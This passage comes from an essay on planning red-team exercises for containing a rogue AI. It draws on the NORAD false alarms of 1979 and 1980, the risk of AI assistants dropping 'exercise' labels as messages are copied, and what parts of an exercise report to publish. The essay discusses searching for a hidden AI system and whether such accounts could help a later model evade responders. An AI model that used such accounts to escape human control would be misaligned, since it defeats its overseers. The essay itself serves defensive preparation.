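It might, if the players face the opponent only once. The US Army's opposing force usually wins too, but the visiting brigade fights it again within days. The responders get a smaller version of that chance when they replay the decisive hour.

Free play should start from a position that the responders could still save. Gruetzemacher divides losses of control into those from which people could recover at extreme cost and those from which they could not recover, and he thinks response plans make sense only for the first kind. A trial run with stand-ins can show whether the responders have a realistic way to win. For the unrecoverable cases, organisers could instead hold a workshop on which safeguard would have kept the situation recoverable. Gruetzemacher suggests, for example, that large power systems should have a physical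 shutdown under human control that no cyber-attack can bypass.

Organisers may be tempted to overcorrect by weakening the opponent until the responders win. The company may then tell its board that it can contain a rogue AI, when its responders have only beaten three people playing a weakened version of one.

### When a test looks like an attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A simulated attack used for testing had got into the live warning computers. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains papers sent to President Carter, including a memo in which Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the episode. Within about a minute, officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches.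 In under six minutes, they judged the warning false.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time at eight minutes from the moment the data appeared. Meanwhile, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's command plane for nuclear war, without him on board. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

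Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure in four months of tests. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although newspapers blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials had refused for lack of money. After the failure, the Air Force paid $16 million for a test site away from the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

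Two more false alerts followed in June 1980. They came from routine line checks, which exercise planners could easily overlook. NORAD checked its communication lines by sending ordinary warning messages in which the number of attacking missiles was zero. A faulty component began replacing some of the zeros with other digits, and the command posts received reports of a mass attack. NORAD then changed the checks to plain test messages that did not look like warnings.

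AI tools add a new way for the "exercise" label to disappear. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical chain in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third cites the briefing as background. If the word "exercise" drops out, an officer sees three reports that agree about a strike that never happened. The article names no exercise in which this has occurred. It recommends labels that survive copying, permissions that expire, and trials in which organisers remove a label to see whether anything stops the message.

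Each of these precautions takes little effort in the one-day example. Every call begins with the word "exercise". The simulated systems have their own accounts and addresses and no connection to live ones, and exercise messages use a format that real alarm software can't read. The opponent's false messages are the most dangerous because they are meant to be convincing, so they go only to people on the list of players. Anyone who doubts a message calls the supposed sender on a number they already have, much as the officers in 1979 checked their other sensors.

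An engineer might also make the opposite mistake and assume that a real alert during the exercise came from the organisers. Each organisation therefore needs someone on duty who isn't playing and who treats every alarm as genuine. Everyone also needs an agreed phrase that means "this is real, stop playing".

### What to publish

A report on the exercise could help real attackers, depending on which details it includes. In the example, an attacker would want to know which messaging system the opponent could read and which company failed to look for the agent. Learning that the responders assumed silence meant success would help an attacker little, but other companies could act on it the next day.

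The public version could therefore describe the format, who played the opponent, the gaps in general terms and the corrections with their deadlines. It should also give the number of rulings the director reversed, since readers could not otherwise tell free play from a script. Hallett's three-month deadline for pandemic exercises seems reasonable here too. The sequence of moves, the names of systems and the exact response times can go to the organisations that have to fix the gaps and to others with the same systems. Britain's councils did not hear of Exercise Alice until years later, and restricting a report too tightly would repeat that mistake.

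Another reason for care with AI exercises is that developers train models on large amounts of published text. A detailed account of how responders search for a hidden AI system could end up in the training data of a later model that somebody has to search for. How much that would help the model is unknown, and the same worry applies to any published security research.

Secrecy should end on a fixed date, perhaps two years after the exercise, unless the director explains in writing why a particular gap is still open. The opponent's leader should be free to publish an account on the same date, checked only for security details. Somani and colleagues want governments to set up disclosure channels and protection for whistleblowers at AI developers. An employee who took part in an exercise could also use those channels if they believe the company removed the worst finding from the report.
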